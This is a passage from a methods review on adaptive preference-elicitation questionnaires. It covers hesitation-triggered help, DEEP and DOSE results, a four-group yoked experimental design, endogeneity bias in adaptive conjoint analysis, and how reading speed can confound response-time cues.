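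The age-specific pauses raised younger people's accuracy from 46% to 70%, almost as high as when the definition was always on the screen (72%). Conrad and colleagues conclude that the shorter pause detected quite accurately when younger people needed help. But younger people also saw a definition for 94% of complicated cases, compared with 72% under the common pause. Because the definition appeared so often, the result provides little evidence that the system can recognise who needs it. Each of these groups also had only ten people.

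Older people gained nothing from having their own pause. Their accuracy was 46%, compared with 50% under the common pause, and they saw definitions in 68% of complicated cases instead of 78%. They also took 61 seconds over each complicated case instead of 41. Only 30% said they would choose a computer over an interviewer next time, compared with 78% of older people under the common pause. Older people's slower answers in general don't mean that they should wait longer for help when they are confused. Adjusting for a person's pace reduces false alarms but delays help that is needed.

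#### Confident mistakes

A system that offers help only when people hesitate misses those who misunderstand a question without realising it. In the first experiment by Conrad and colleagues, with 54 participants, the program offered a definition only after an unusually long pause. Only 8 of the 22 people who could receive such an offer got one. Some of the rest had already asked for a definition, but others answered before the time limit, often wrongly. They saw no reason to doubt their understanding of an ordinary word like "bedroom".

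As a remedy, Conrad and colleagues suggest a lower time limit as well as an upper one, so that the program also offers a definition after a very quick answer and lets the person answer again. They report that this improved accuracy in a spoken questionnaire. The rule is less attractive for preferences, because someone who takes the $25 at once may have misread the offer or may just be very impatient, and the program would keep asking impatient people whether they were sure.

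Better instructions may help more than better timing. In the same experiment, the researchers told some people only that definitions were available, and told others that they might not get the right answer without them. Accuracy on complicated cases was 52% in the first group and 81% in the second. The second group asked for definitions just as often when the case was straightforward, but spent less time on them. Before building a detector, a researcher could try explaining at the start exactly when and how the $40 will arrive.

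The format of the help seems to matter less. *Classifying Mouse Movements and Providing Help in Web Surveys* compared unsolicited help delivered by text, audio recording and chat. Accuracy was the same for all three, and participants preferred the text.

### A personal threshold that keeps changing

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed pause with a threshold for each person that moves after every question. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, in four blocks of 20. The system works as follows:

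1. In the first block, people rate their mental effort after each question. The program uses the ratings to adjust two formulas, one for cursor movements and one for skin conductance, to that person.
2. On each later question, both formulas produce a score. They also take into account whether the question is hard for people in general.
3. If the higher of the two scores exceeds the threshold, a box asks whether the person wants help. Those who accept select any part of the question, and a language model explains it.
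4. After the answer, the program raises or lowers the threshold.

Using the higher score makes the system sensitive, since either cue is enough to flag confusion. Requiring both would produce fewer false alarms but miss more confused people.

The threshold starts at 12 and changes by these amounts, where a lower threshold means more help:

| What happened | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
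| No offer | +1 | -4 |
| Person accepted help | -1 | -2 |
| Person declined help | +4 | +2 |

If someone's score of 10 is too low to trigger an offer of help and they answer wrongly, the threshold drops to 8, so the same score would trigger an offer on the next question. The threshold changes most after the program's clearest mistakes, which are failing to offer help to someone who needed it and offering help to someone who didn't.

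To test the rule, Liu and colleagues also had every participant use a version that reversed each change and one that changed the threshold at random. The order of the three versions varied.

| Result per block of 20 questions | Normal rule | Random changes | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers of help | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Accepted offers | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
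| Agreement with people's own reports of needing help | 61% | 48% | 43% |

Accuracy rose from 41% in the first block, before the program offered any help, to 62%. Two thirds of that rise also occurred when the threshold changed at random, which brought accuracy to 55%. The gap of seven percentage points between 62% and 55% is therefore a better estimate of the rule's own contribution.

Even that seven-point gap could reflect the number of offers as well as their timing, because the normal rule also produced more offers. The difference in offers was not statistically significant, but with only 32 people, this doesn't show that the numbers were equal. Seven points is 1.4 questions in a block of 20, and people accepted about three more explanations under the normal rule. If half of those extra explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one, they would account for the whole gap, regardless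 of their timing.

Liu and colleagues cite acceptance rates as evidence that timing mattered. The average person accepted 68% of offers under the normal rule, 44% under random changes and 39% under the reversed rule. When all offers are pooled, the rates are closer together, at 69%, 61% and 52%, probably because some people in the comparison versions received very few offers. The reversed rule makes this likely because it raises the threshold by four whenever someone who needed help didn't get it. A fairer comparison would give each person the same number of offers in each version and change only when they appear.

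The interviews afterwards suggest that people adapt to such a system too. Some accepted help when they were only half sure of an answer, and others even when they were certain. Several described waiting for an offer that never came. Once people do this, a long pause may mean they expect help, and a program that responds by helping sooner will encourage more waiting.

### Feedback when no answer is correct

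Liu and colleagues' rule depends on whether each answer was right, so a preference program can't use it unchanged. When the program offers help, however, the direction of the change depends only on whether the person accepts. Correctness affects the size of the change, and a designer could use an average instead.

When the program doesn't offer help, the rule raises the threshold after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one. Answers about preferences aren't correct or wrong, so the program has no basis for choosing between the two. If it ignores these questions, it can adjust the threshold only after it offers help. Someone whose threshold starts too high would then receive no offers, and their threshold would never change. A preference program therefore needs another sign that it has missed someone's confusion.

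The program could ask about the $40 again later and treat a changed answer as a sign of confusion it had missed. Liu and colleagues suggest using consistency as a substitute for accuracy. But people also change their answers when they value two options almost equally. With the noise assumed at the start, a person with k = 0.01 who understands everything would give different answers about 40% of the time if asked the $30 question twice. Someone who misreads the offer the same way both times would look consistent. Repeating questions also leaves room for fewer new ones.

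**Stated confidence.** Asking "How sure are you?" takes less time, but people who are nearly indifferent between the options would probably also report low confidence. It would be better to ask separately how sure people are that they understood the offer and how sure they are of their choice. Only low confidence in their understanding should lower the threshold for offering help. Neither question would catch people who confidently misread "bedroom".

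**Reports of needing help.** After each question, Liu and colleagues asked people whether they had needed help, but used the replies only to evaluate the system. A preference program could instead use them to adjust the rule's threshold, lowering it by four after a "yes" and raising it by one after a "no". This works even when a question has no correct answer, but people have to recognise their own confusion, and the extra question could teach them to expect help.

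A click on a help button is a clearer sign of confusion, since the person has made an effort to get an explanation. But not clicking is weak evidence that someone understands. In the second experiment by Conrad and colleagues, where definitions appeared only on request, younger people asked for them in 34% of complicated cases and older people in 6%, although most of them needed one. A program that treated not asking as proof of understanding would steadily withdraw help from the older group.

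The program could also keep using correctness by adding a few questions about the payments themselves, such as "If you wait, how much will you receive in total on day 30?" These have right answers, so the program could use them at the start to set each person's threshold with the original rule. Once the real choices began, it would have to hold the threshold fixed or adjust it only after offers of help. However, people hesitate over a sum or a date mainly because they are confused, whereas they may hesitate over a choice because both options appeal to them. A threshold learned from the factual questions could therefore bring up explanations whenever someone found two options nearly equal, and an explanation at that moment may tip the choice.

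## Testing adaptive questioning against fixed questionnaires

Each way of responding to a slow answer assumes a reason for the delay, so it takes an experiment to show whether the response improves the estimate of a person's preferences. Randomly giving half the participants a fixed questionnaire and the other half a cue-adaptive one would show which produces better estimates, but not whether responding to hesitation made the difference. The cue-adaptive program also adapts to participants' answers and may show them more explanations or easier questions, any of which could improve the estimates.

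### Four groups

A fair test needs at least four groups, with random assignment.

| Group | What determines the next question |
|---|---|
| Fixed | A list set before the session |
| Answer-adaptive | The person's own answers |
| Cue-adaptive | The person's own answers and own hesitation |
| Yoked | The person's own answers and someone else's hesitation |

Each person in the yoked group has a partner in the cue-adaptive group. Suppose Anna is in the cue-adaptive group and hesitates at her second and fifth questions. The program gives her a finer question after the second and explains the payment dates after the fifth. Her partner Ben gets the same changes at the same points, whether or not he hesitates himself, but his finer question is based on his own estimate of k.

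If the cue-adaptive group does better than the yoked group, reading a person's own cues was useful. Liu and colleagues compared their normal rule with random changes to the help threshold, but this showed the benefit less clearly because the normal rule also produced more offers of help.

The cue-adaptive group also has to do better than the answer-adaptive group. Badly timed explanations might confuse people like Ben, in which case the cue-adaptive group would do better than the yoked group even if leaving everyone alone worked just as well.

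If the program uses response times to estimate preferences and chooses questions from that estimate, it can choose Ben's questions using Anna's hesitations in place of his own. If Anna took 1.8 times her usual time on her third answer, the program treats Ben's third answer as if it took 1.8 times his usual time. After the session, the researcher discards these borrowed times and estimates Ben's preferences from his own choices and times.

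The final estimates for all four groups should come from the same model of choices and response times. A computer can also record response times during a fixed questionnaire, and they may improve those estimates just as much. Without a common model, the cue-adaptive group's measured advantage would reflect better statistics as well as better questions.

### Equal questions or equal minutes

Which method does better can depend on whether the groups get the same number of questions or the same amount of time. In the running example, after a fast choice of the $40, a program that used response times gained slightly more per answer by asking about $40 again, but more per second by asking about $50.

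Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, compared standard price lists with DEEP, a procedure that chooses each question based on earlier answers. According to the paper's manuscript, DEEP measured time preferences with 20 questions in 2.42 minutes on average, while the price lists took 75 choices and 4.04 minutes. DEEP used 73% fewer choices but only 40% less time. Each DEEP question took about 7.3 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for each row of a list, probably because people can fill in the rest of a list quickly once they know where they want to switch.

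A researcher who saves the estimate and the elapsed time after every answer can compare the two methods both after the same number of questions and after the same amount of time. Giving everyone the same number of questions is better than announcing a time limit, because a deadline would change the pace that the program interprets.

Delays between questions should also be the same in every group. DEEP avoids delays by looking up each question in a table that covers every possible series of answers. For 16 questions with two answers each, the table has 65,535 rows. If the program also sorted each answer into fast, normal or slow, the table would need more than 560 billion rows. A cue-adaptive program would therefore have to calculate its questions during the session, which is feasible. *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design* (Imai and Camerer, 2016)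 describes an answer-adaptive program that prepared each question in 50 to 70 milliseconds.

### What to measure

No single outcome is enough to judge a protocol, because each can make a poor one look good.

| Outcome | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery in simulation | Whether the method finds a known true value | The simulated people may behave exactly as the method assumes |
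| Prediction of hold-out questions | Whether the estimate applies to new choices | One group may get easier hold-out questions |
| Stability on retest | How much the estimate varies between sessions | People may repeat a habit or a misreading |
| Behaviour outside the task | Whether the estimate helps to predict real decisions | Many other things affect those decisions |
| Completion time | How much of people's time the protocol takes | Fast answers may be careless |
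| Drop-out | Whether people are willing to finish | If confused people leave, the remaining data look better |

Hold-out questions need to be the same for every group, because testing each group on leftover questions from its own protocol would penalise the adaptive groups. Adaptive protocols tend to ask questions on which the respondent is close to indifferent, and even a perfect model often predicts those answers wrongly. In the running example, a researcher who knew that someone's k was 0.01 would still predict only 72% of their answers to the $30 question correctly, compared with 95% for the $40 question.

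Stability is also hard to compare across studies. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 358 measures of risk preference and found that stability differed markedly, even between measures of the same broad type. A correlation of 0.45 between two sessions may be good for one measure and interval but poor for another, so the groups need similar participants and the same interval between sessions.

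Predicting real behaviour is the most demanding test of a questionnaire, but more precise estimates of preferences may not improve those predictions. Bokern, Linde and Riedl (2023) found that risk preferences inferred from choices were at best weakly related to behaviour in the field, even after correcting for measurement error. Self-reported measures of risk-taking did better. If the choices in a questionnaire have little to do with someone's investments or health, adapting the questions won't make it much better at predicting them.

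### Gains in simulation

In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier version of DOSE on 10,000 simulated people. They gave the simulated people a realistic spread of preferences and consistency, based on the results of 120 students in earlier experiments. In the table, inaccuracy is the average distance between the estimate and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

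| Method | Inaccuracy for loss aversion | Inaccuracy for risk aversion | Rank correlation with true risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% | 0.66 |
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% | 0.79 |
| Price lists | 36% | 37% | 0.45 |
| One choice from six lotteries | not measured | 35% | 0.28 |

The 2024 paper *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* also reports that DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations.

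The simulated people used the same formulas for utility and mistakes as DOSE. When Chapman and colleagues gave DOSE the wrong utility formula, the correlation for risk aversion fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75. But the simulated people still made mistakes according to DOSE's formula, and they never got tired or misread a question.

The methods in the table also differ in more than whether their questions adapt. A price list yields one switching point, whereas DOSE combines 10 or 20 answers and allows for mistakes in any of them. DOSE would probably keep some of its advantage if it asked everyone the same 20 questions.

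#### Replaying real answers

In another analysis, Chapman and colleagues better isolated the effect of how questions are chosen. The 120 students had each answered 140 questions, and the researchers used these recorded answers to simulate adaptive questioning. DOSE chose a question, the researchers looked up the student's answer and updated the estimate, and DOSE chose again. They then repeated this with the questions in random order, using the same estimation method.

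After 20 questions, the DOSE estimates differed by about 12% from the estimates based on all 140 answers. Estimates from 20 random questions differed by 21% to 22%. Random questioning needed about 45 questions to match DOSE's 20-question accuracy for loss aversion and about 55 for risk aversion.

These gains come from real students' answers, mistakes included. But the students originally answered in a different order, so the replay cannot show how they would have reacted to a personalised series of questions.

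A researcher could test a cue-adaptive protocol in the same way, by looking up the response time along with each answer and letting a slow answer change the next question. The recorded times would need a correction for practice, because a question that DOSE asks third may have come 90th in the original session. The replay would work only for changes to the order or granularity of questions, because the recorded data can't show how someone would have answered after reading an explanation.

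#### Limits on what better questions can do

Imai and Camerer simulated a task in which people divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment. The program can make waiting more or less attractive by changing how much a token is worth on each date. It estimates patience, present bias (the extra weight someone gives to immediate money) and how quickly additional money loses its appeal.

The program considered 175 combinations of these parameters. For each combination, the researchers simulated 100 sessions in which it was the correct one. Adaptive questions identified the right combination more often than fixed or random ones. But when additional money lost its appeal quickly, the parameters were hard to recover whichever questions the program asked. With noisier choices, even adaptive questions sometimes identified the right combination less than half the time.

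### Gains with real people

#### Predicting new answers

Toubia and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to DEEP or price lists, for either risk or time preferences. After each answer, DEEP finds the most likely parameter values, then chooses the question expected to sharpen the peak of the posterior the most.

Everyone answered eight hold-out questions first, so neither protocol could affect those answers. In the risk groups, people stated the most they would pay for each of eight gambles. In the time groups, they named amounts that would make an earlier and a later payment equally attractive. The prediction errors below are for the median person.

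| | Risk, DEEP | Risk, price lists | Time, DEEP | Time, price lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 125 | 128 | 150 | 146 |
| Choices | 16 | 35 rows in 3 lists | 20 | 75 rows in 15 lists |
| Average time | 2.95 minutes | 3.26 minutes | 2.42 minutes | 4.04 minutes |
| Average prediction error | $8.40 | $12.83 | $17.31 | $17.43 |

For risk, DEEP reduced the error by about a third in roughly the same time. But Toubia and colleagues used different calculations for the two groups as well as different questions. For DEEP, they used everyone's answers to pull unusual estimates towards the group's average. For the price lists, they calculated each person's parameters directly from three switching points, which produced some extreme values.

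For time preferences, the researchers used the same estimation method in both groups, and the prediction errors were almost identical. Pooling people's answers may therefore explain much of DEEP's advantage for risk. The clearest benefit of adaptive questions in this experiment is that they took 40% less time.

DEEP and the price list had equal hold-out errors, but the average discount rate was higher in the DEEP group. Leaving present bias aside, $40 in a month was worth about $32 today at the DEEP average and $36 at the price-list average. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the groups should have been about equally patient, so the questions probably affected the estimates. The hold-out errors are no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

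#### Reducing uncertainty faster

In an online experiment, Imai and Camerer gave people 20 hypothetical token questions in an adaptive, fixed or random order. They used the same model for all three groups, so the comparison isolates the choice of questions.

After five answers, an average of 15 of the 175 combinations still had a probability above 1% in the adaptive group, compared with 28 in each of the other groups. Those groups needed ten questions to narrow the possibilities to 15.

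The adaptive questions worked by avoiding repetition. Nearly half of all responses put every token on one date. If someone gives all 100 tokens to the later date in several similar questions, the answers after the first add little information. The adaptive program made waiting less attractive until the person switched. Of the 44 people in the adaptive group, 31 tended to switch between favouring the earlier and the later date.

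This result shows how quickly the program narrowed its estimates, but not whether they were accurate. Imai and Camerer fixed the amount of choice noise in advance, at the lowest value their software could handle. If a program assumes that people make almost no mistakes, a few answers can rule out nearly every possible value, including the true one. Many estimates were also at the edge of the permitted range, so some people's true values may have been outside it. Testing the methods on the same hold-out questions would show whether faster narrowing led to better predictions.

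#### Stability and speed

Chapman and colleagues then used DOSE in a survey of 2,000 US adults, with ten questions about risk and ten about time. They also had participants complete price lists, and all the choices could affect participants' payment. About six months later, 1,465 of the participants took the survey again. The table gives the correlation between participants' results in the two surveys.

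| Preference | DOSE | Price lists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.40 | not measured |
| Risk aversion | 0.45 | 0.29 and 0.26 |
| Patience | 0.47 | 0.28 and 0.20 |

DOSE was clearly more stable, but as in the simulations, it also combined more answers and allowed for mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Comparing DOSE with a fixed set of ten simple choices, analysed in the same way, would show how much adaptation contributed.

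The ten DOSE questions about risk took a median of 115 seconds with instructions, and the ten about time took 107 seconds. The instructions and first task with price lists took 259 seconds. Everyone answered the DOSE questions first, so they may have been slower on the price lists from fatigue or faster from practice. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference, but randomising the order would give a better estimate of its size.

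The survey also gives reason for caution about using speed to detect unreliable answers. With DOSE, people with higher cognitive ability were less averse to risk (a correlation of -0.21). The price lists showed almost no relationship overall (-0.04), but showed a clear one among the half of participants whose DOSE answers were most consistent with each other.

This relationship did not appear when the researchers selected people by response time instead of consistency. It did appear among particularly fast people once they kept only the consistent ones, so evidently many fast answers were good. A program can estimate consistency from choices alone, although ten questions measure it only roughly. In a test of hesitation, the answer-adaptive group's program should therefore already track consistency. Otherwise, researchers may credit response times with detecting noise that they could have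 found from the answers alone.

Toubia and colleagues describe a study of MBA students that suggests a similar problem with slow answers. The median time for the DEEP risk questions was 3.54 minutes, but the average was 7.42 because some students took far longer. Some reported that they were calculating expected values. A program that interpreted their slowness as indifference or confusion would have misread people who were working unusually carefully.

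#### Behaviour outside the task

Toubia and colleagues also describe a study of 244 homeowners. According to DEEP, those who owed more on their mortgage than their home was worth had higher discount rates and stronger present bias than the other homeowners. A standard method in the same study showed no difference between the two groups.

The difference DEEP found is encouraging, since noisy measurement can hide a real relationship. But falling house prices can leave patient people with the same debts, so the study does not show that impatience caused the problem. It also does not show whether DEEP found the difference because of its questions or its estimation method.

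### Studies that come close to testing hesitation

The results for DEEP, DOSE and Imai and Camerer's program support choosing each question based on earlier answers, especially when time is short, but provide no evidence that hesitation should change the next question. A direct test needs live participants, questions about preferences, and a program that responds to hesitation during the session. Several studies have two of these three.

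| Study | Live people | Preference questions | Program responds to timing or hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | No, simulated | Yes | Yes |
| Conrad and colleagues | Yes | No, factual | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No, general knowledge | Yes |
| Imai and Camerer | Yes | Yes | No |

These findings do not fill the gap, even when combined. Real people's response times are less informative than those of the simulated people in the bandit study, and help that improves answers to factual questions might change a preference. Imai and Camerer's experiment shows that adaptive questions can narrow the possibilities faster, but it does not show that using response times would narrow them further.

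However, their experiment could be extended fairly easily, because the program already recorded response times and the movements of the slider that people used to divide the tokens. Imai and Camerer suggest using slow answers as evidence of near-ties, which the program could do before selecting the next question.

Comparing the cue-adaptive and yoked groups would require the most people because their sessions would be so similar. If cue-adaptive questions reduced the average prediction error by 0.2 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 across all four, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 44 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. If the budget is too small for four groups, the fixed group is the best one to drop,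 since DEEP and Imai and Camerer's program have both already been compared with fixed questionnaires. The remaining three groups would need about 1,200 people.

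## How adaptation can distort the values it infers

Cue-adaptive questions could distort the estimates for particular people even if an experiment showed that they improve predictions of new choices on average. The program asks some questions only because the person hesitated, so the list of questions itself carries information about that person, unlike the list in a fixed questionnaire.

### When the choice of questions drops out

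For each question q, let c be the choice, t the response time and h everything recorded before that question. Let θ stand for the person's k along with any other unknown traits, such as caution. The probability of the whole session is the product, over all the questions, of

P(q | h, θ) × P(c, t | q, h, θ)

The first factor describes how the program picks a question, and the second describes how the person responds. If the program picks each question using only the recorded history, the first factor is the same for every θ. It then cancels in Bayes' rule, so the researcher can estimate k as if the questions had come from a fixed list.

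This needs a complete record. If a webcam detects a frown and the program asks an easier question without saving the frown, the first factor no longer cancels, because the choice of the easier question is now evidence about the person that the researcher cannot weigh. The second factor also has to be right, including any effect of earlier questions on later answers.

#### Throwing the times away

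An example shows how far off the estimate can be if the researcher uses response times to choose the questions but omits them from the analysis. Suppose that, after someone chooses the $40, the program offers $42 if the decision took more than a second and $30 otherwise. One person accepts the $40, is then offered $42, and accepts that too. The table uses the same four values of k as before, with a = 1 and a drift of 0.2 per dollar.

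| What the analysis includes | k = 0.005 | k = 0.015 | k = 0.025 | k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Both choices, ignoring why the program asked about $42 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Both choices, and the fact that the first took over a second | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Without the response times, the researcher would call k = 0.005 the most likely value, but the times make k = 0.015 almost three times as likely as 0.005. The error is in the opposite direction for people who answered quickly and saw the $30, so differences in patience among those who accept the $40 look smaller than they are. A researcher who has lost the times but knows the rule can correct much of this error, because the $42 question appears only after a slow first answer.

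The yoked group in the proposed experiment doesn't have this problem, because Anna's hesitations carry no information about Ben's k.

#### A trait missing from the model

Keeping all the data doesn't help if the model of the person is wrong. Suppose fatigue cuts people's drift to a quarter, making them slower and more error-prone, and the model has no term for fatigue. The table compares a tired, patient person with a rested, less patient one.

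| Offer in 30 days | Tired, k = 0.005: accepts | Mean decision time | Rested, k = 0.015: accepts | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 53% | 1.00 s | 15% | 0.81 s |
| $40 | 73% | 0.93 s | 74% | 0.92 s |
| $42 | 76% | 0.90 s | 83% | 0.83 s |
| $80 | 99% | 0.44 s | over 99% | 0.17 s |

The two people respond almost identically to the $40 question. Offers of $30 and $80 would tell them apart, but a program that treats slow answers as near-ties asks about $38 and $42 instead, so it misses the answers that could reveal its mistake. A fixed list with a wide range of offers would include such questions, and fatigue would show up as noisy answers to the easy ones.

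The remedy is to include fatigue in the model as another unknown and to keep a few easy questions in the session to estimate it from.

### The dispute over adaptive conjoint questions

Marketing researchers argued about adaptive questions in conjoint analysis long before anyone proposed using hesitation to choose them. Conjoint analysis infers how much people value each feature of a product from their judgments of whole products. In a popular program, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), people first rate the features. The program then shows them pairs of products that it predicts they will like about equally, and they rate how strongly they prefer one to the other.

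Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that choosing questions whose options seem nearly tied inflates the estimated values, and inflates small values proportionally more than large ones. Suppose, for example, that a pocket is worth 60 points to someone and a handle 40, and that the first answer is equally likely to be 30 points too high or 30 points too low.

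1. The program asks the person to compare a bag that has only the pocket with one that has only the handle. The true difference is 20, so the answer is either 50 or -10 in favour of the pocket.
2. If the answer is 50, the handle looks less valuable, so the program asks about the handle alone. On average it gets the correct 40, and it puts the pocket at 40 + 50 = 90.
3. If the answer is -10, the pocket looks less valuable, so the program asks about that. On average it gets the correct 60, and it puts the handle at 60 + 10 = 70.

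The average estimate is 75 for the pocket and 55 for the handle. Both are 15 points too high, which is 25% for the pocket and almost 38% for the handle. If the program always asked about the handle second, both averages would be correct.

Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, when one pair among many candidates looks closest to a tie, the program has often underestimated the difference between its two options. In their simulation of 1,000 identical people answering 20 ACA questions, the estimates were 11% to 18% too high. The bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, which shows that it arose because earlier errors influenced later questions.

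The consequences were modest. One feature of a laptop bag was worth $150 to the simulated buyers, but its estimated value was $142 because the estimated value of money was also too high. This would matter only to a manufacturer whose costs fell between those two figures. Hauser and Toubia conclude that the biases are about as large as ordinary response error.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that once the answers have been collected, a researcher who follows the likelihood principle can ignore how the program chose its questions. The principle holds that the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about a parameter. Their argument applies the factorisation above to ratings.

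Both sides are right, because they answer different questions. Hauser and Toubia ask how far off the estimates would be, on average, if the same person went through the session many times. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what a researcher should believe after seeing one session. In the pocket and handle example, a Bayesian with no prior view about their values would also arrive at 90 and 40, or at 60 and 70, so adaptation can be "ignorable" and still produce biased estimates. But if the prior matches the actual spread of values among people, the Bayesian estimates are correct on average across everyone, though still too high or too low for people with particular values.

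#### Pooling answers from different people

A second bias appears when researchers pool answers from people whose values differ. Suppose the values of the pocket and the handle both vary evenly between 0 and 60, and everyone answers without error. The program's second question is always about the feature that a person values less, so the answers to it average 20, although each feature's average value is 30.

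However, each person's first answer gives the difference between the two values. Someone who rates the pocket 15 points higher and then puts the handle at 20 must value the pocket at 35. Including both answers in the analysis removes the bias in this example. For ACA, the same logic means including the initial ratings too, since the program uses them to choose pairs.

Hauser and Toubia also analyzed data from 80 real people who answered ACA questions and 88 who answered a fixed set. When they estimated each person's values separately, the ACA values were 42% higher on average than those from the fixed questions. When they pooled everyone, the ACA values were 53% lower. The groups may have differed somewhat by chance, but the direction of the difference depended on the method of analysis, which is a good reason to include a comparison group that answers fixed questions.

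They found no such bias in an adaptive method that asked for plain choices instead of ratings. That is reassuring for answer-adaptive protocols, but less so for cue-adaptive ones, because a choice with a response time measures how strongly someone prefers an option, which makes it closer to a rating. Nobody seems to have checked whether the winner's curse returns when a program uses response times to find near-ties.

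### How adaptation spoils its own cue

Konovalov and Krajbich left their adaptive session out of their response-time estimates because its questions moved towards indifference, which tends to slow answers, while practice sped people up. These two effects can offset each other.

Suppose someone has a drift of 2 on the first question and 0.5 on the tenth. With a = 1, the mean decision time rises from 0.48 to 0.92 seconds. If practice cuts reading and clicking from 1.5 seconds to 1.0, the total falls from 1.98 to 1.92 seconds. Based on total time, the tenth question would seem slightly easier, although the preference was only a quarter as strong.

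In Konovalov and Krajbich's adaptive session, answers were still slowest at indifference, but the pattern was less clear. The t statistic, an effect's size divided by its uncertainty, was -4.4, compared with -7.5 to -9.9 in the other tasks. A smaller sample doesn't explain the gap, since the adaptive session had about 1,800 answers and the task with the -7.5 had about 1,400. The pattern was probably less clear partly because adaptive questions cluster near indifference, which leaves few easy questions for comparison.

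More data from the same kind of session wouldn't separate the two effects, because later questions are nearly always closer to a tie. A researcher could estimate the effect of practice from earlier participants who answered in random order. They could also insert preset questions at random points in each session, but even two of these would take up almost 30% of a seven-question session.

### Slow readers who look undecided

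Response times also depend on who is answering. Konovalov and Krajbich give the example of two people who both choose the later payment, and warn that the slower one may just be older or use a different strategy. Reading in a second language or on a small phone screen could also slow people down. If a designer sets a program's time limit by testing it on fast readers, the program may treat slower readers as undecided.

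Suppose the program treats any response that takes over 2.5 seconds as a near-tie. Fast readers need 1.5 seconds to read the $40 offer and press a button, and slow readers need 2.3 seconds. For everyone, a = 1.

| Person | Chance that the program sees a near-tie |
|---|---|
| Fast reader, clear preference (k = 0.005) | 8% |
| Fast reader, weak preference (k = 0.015) | 33% |
| Slow reader, clear preference (k = 0.005) | 86% |
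| Slow reader, weak preference (k = 0.015) | 94% |

A 0.8-second difference in reading time outweighs the difference in preference. Most slow readers with a clear preference would get questions about $38 and $42, which reveal little about them, while similar fast readers would get more useful questions.

Underestimating reading time also distorts the estimates of k. A slow reader with k = 0.005 who accepts the $40 typically takes 2.8 seconds in total. If the program allows only 1.5 seconds for reading, it calculates a decision time of 1.3 seconds instead of 0.5. The probability of k = 0.005 then drops from 55% to 23%, and the average estimate of k rises from 0.011 to 0.015.

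Slowness pulls every estimate towards the indifference point, so patient people appear less patient than they are and very impatient people appear more patient. If most slow and fast readers are patient, a study could report that slow readers are less patient than fast readers, even if the two groups have identical preferences.

#### Testing personal baselines

One remedy is to measure each person's usual pace. The program could start with three practice screens that show a typical offer and tell the person which button to press. Subtracting the average time spent on these screens from each later response time removes the reading time. In the example, the slow reader with a clear preference would then have the same 8% chance of triggering the near-tie rule as the fast reader.

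But three screens give only a rough average. If a person's practice times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the average has a standard error of about 0.23 seconds. Underestimating the reading time by that much doubles the rate of false near-ties to 16%. People may also skim an offer when they already know which button to press.

A baseline for reading doesn't correct for caution either. Someone with a = 2 and k = 0.005 takes more than a second to decide about the $40 in 42% of cases, compared with 8% for someone with a = 1. The practice screens would show no difference between these two people, because the screens involve no decisions.

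An adaptive program asks mostly about near-ties, so a person's average time on the real questions already includes a lot of indecision. Subtracting that average as a baseline removes part of the hesitation signal the program is meant to measure.

Fitting caution, pace and preference separately for each person takes a lot of data. When Konovalov and Krajbich tried it, the correlation between estimates from response times and estimates from choices rose from 0.52 to 0.74 for one fairness parameter, but fell from 0.39 to 0.09 for the other, which had only 48 questions. A session of seven or eight questions is too short to estimate that many parameters for each person.

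A more modest approach starts everyone at the average pace, with wide uncertainty, and shifts towards the person's own pace as the answers come in. Until the program has enough answers to estimate someone's pace, it should rely mostly on their choices. Starting from an age-group average, as Conrad and colleagues did with their time limits for definitions, can replace one misjudgment with another, because some people are faster or slower than their age group.

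Whatever the baseline, the researcher can check for misreading by asking everyone a few of the same questions and estimating preferences with and without response times. If two groups seem to differ only when the analysis includes response times, they probably differ in how quickly they answer rather than in what they prefer.

### Preferences that form during the questions

We have assumed so far that each person has a fixed k for the program to find, but few people have ever thought about exactly how much they would need to be paid to wait 30 days. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people in unfamiliar situations develop their preferences as they make decisions, so their first few choices may not match their later ones. If so, the questions can influence the preferences they are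 meant to measure, and a program that picks questions in response to hesitation has more influence on people who hesitate.

One way this can happen is through anchoring, where a number people have just seen pulls their judgment towards it. After a slow answer to the $40 question, a program that looks for a near-tie offers $42 and $38. The person sees three amounts close to $40 and may start to think of $40 as the normal price of a month's wait. Someone equally patient who answered quickly might see $30 and then $50, and not get that impression.

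The order of the questions can also matter. A $40 offer may look stingy after an offer of $80 and generous after one of $30. A coarse question meant to check understanding could therefore change the answer to the next, finer question.

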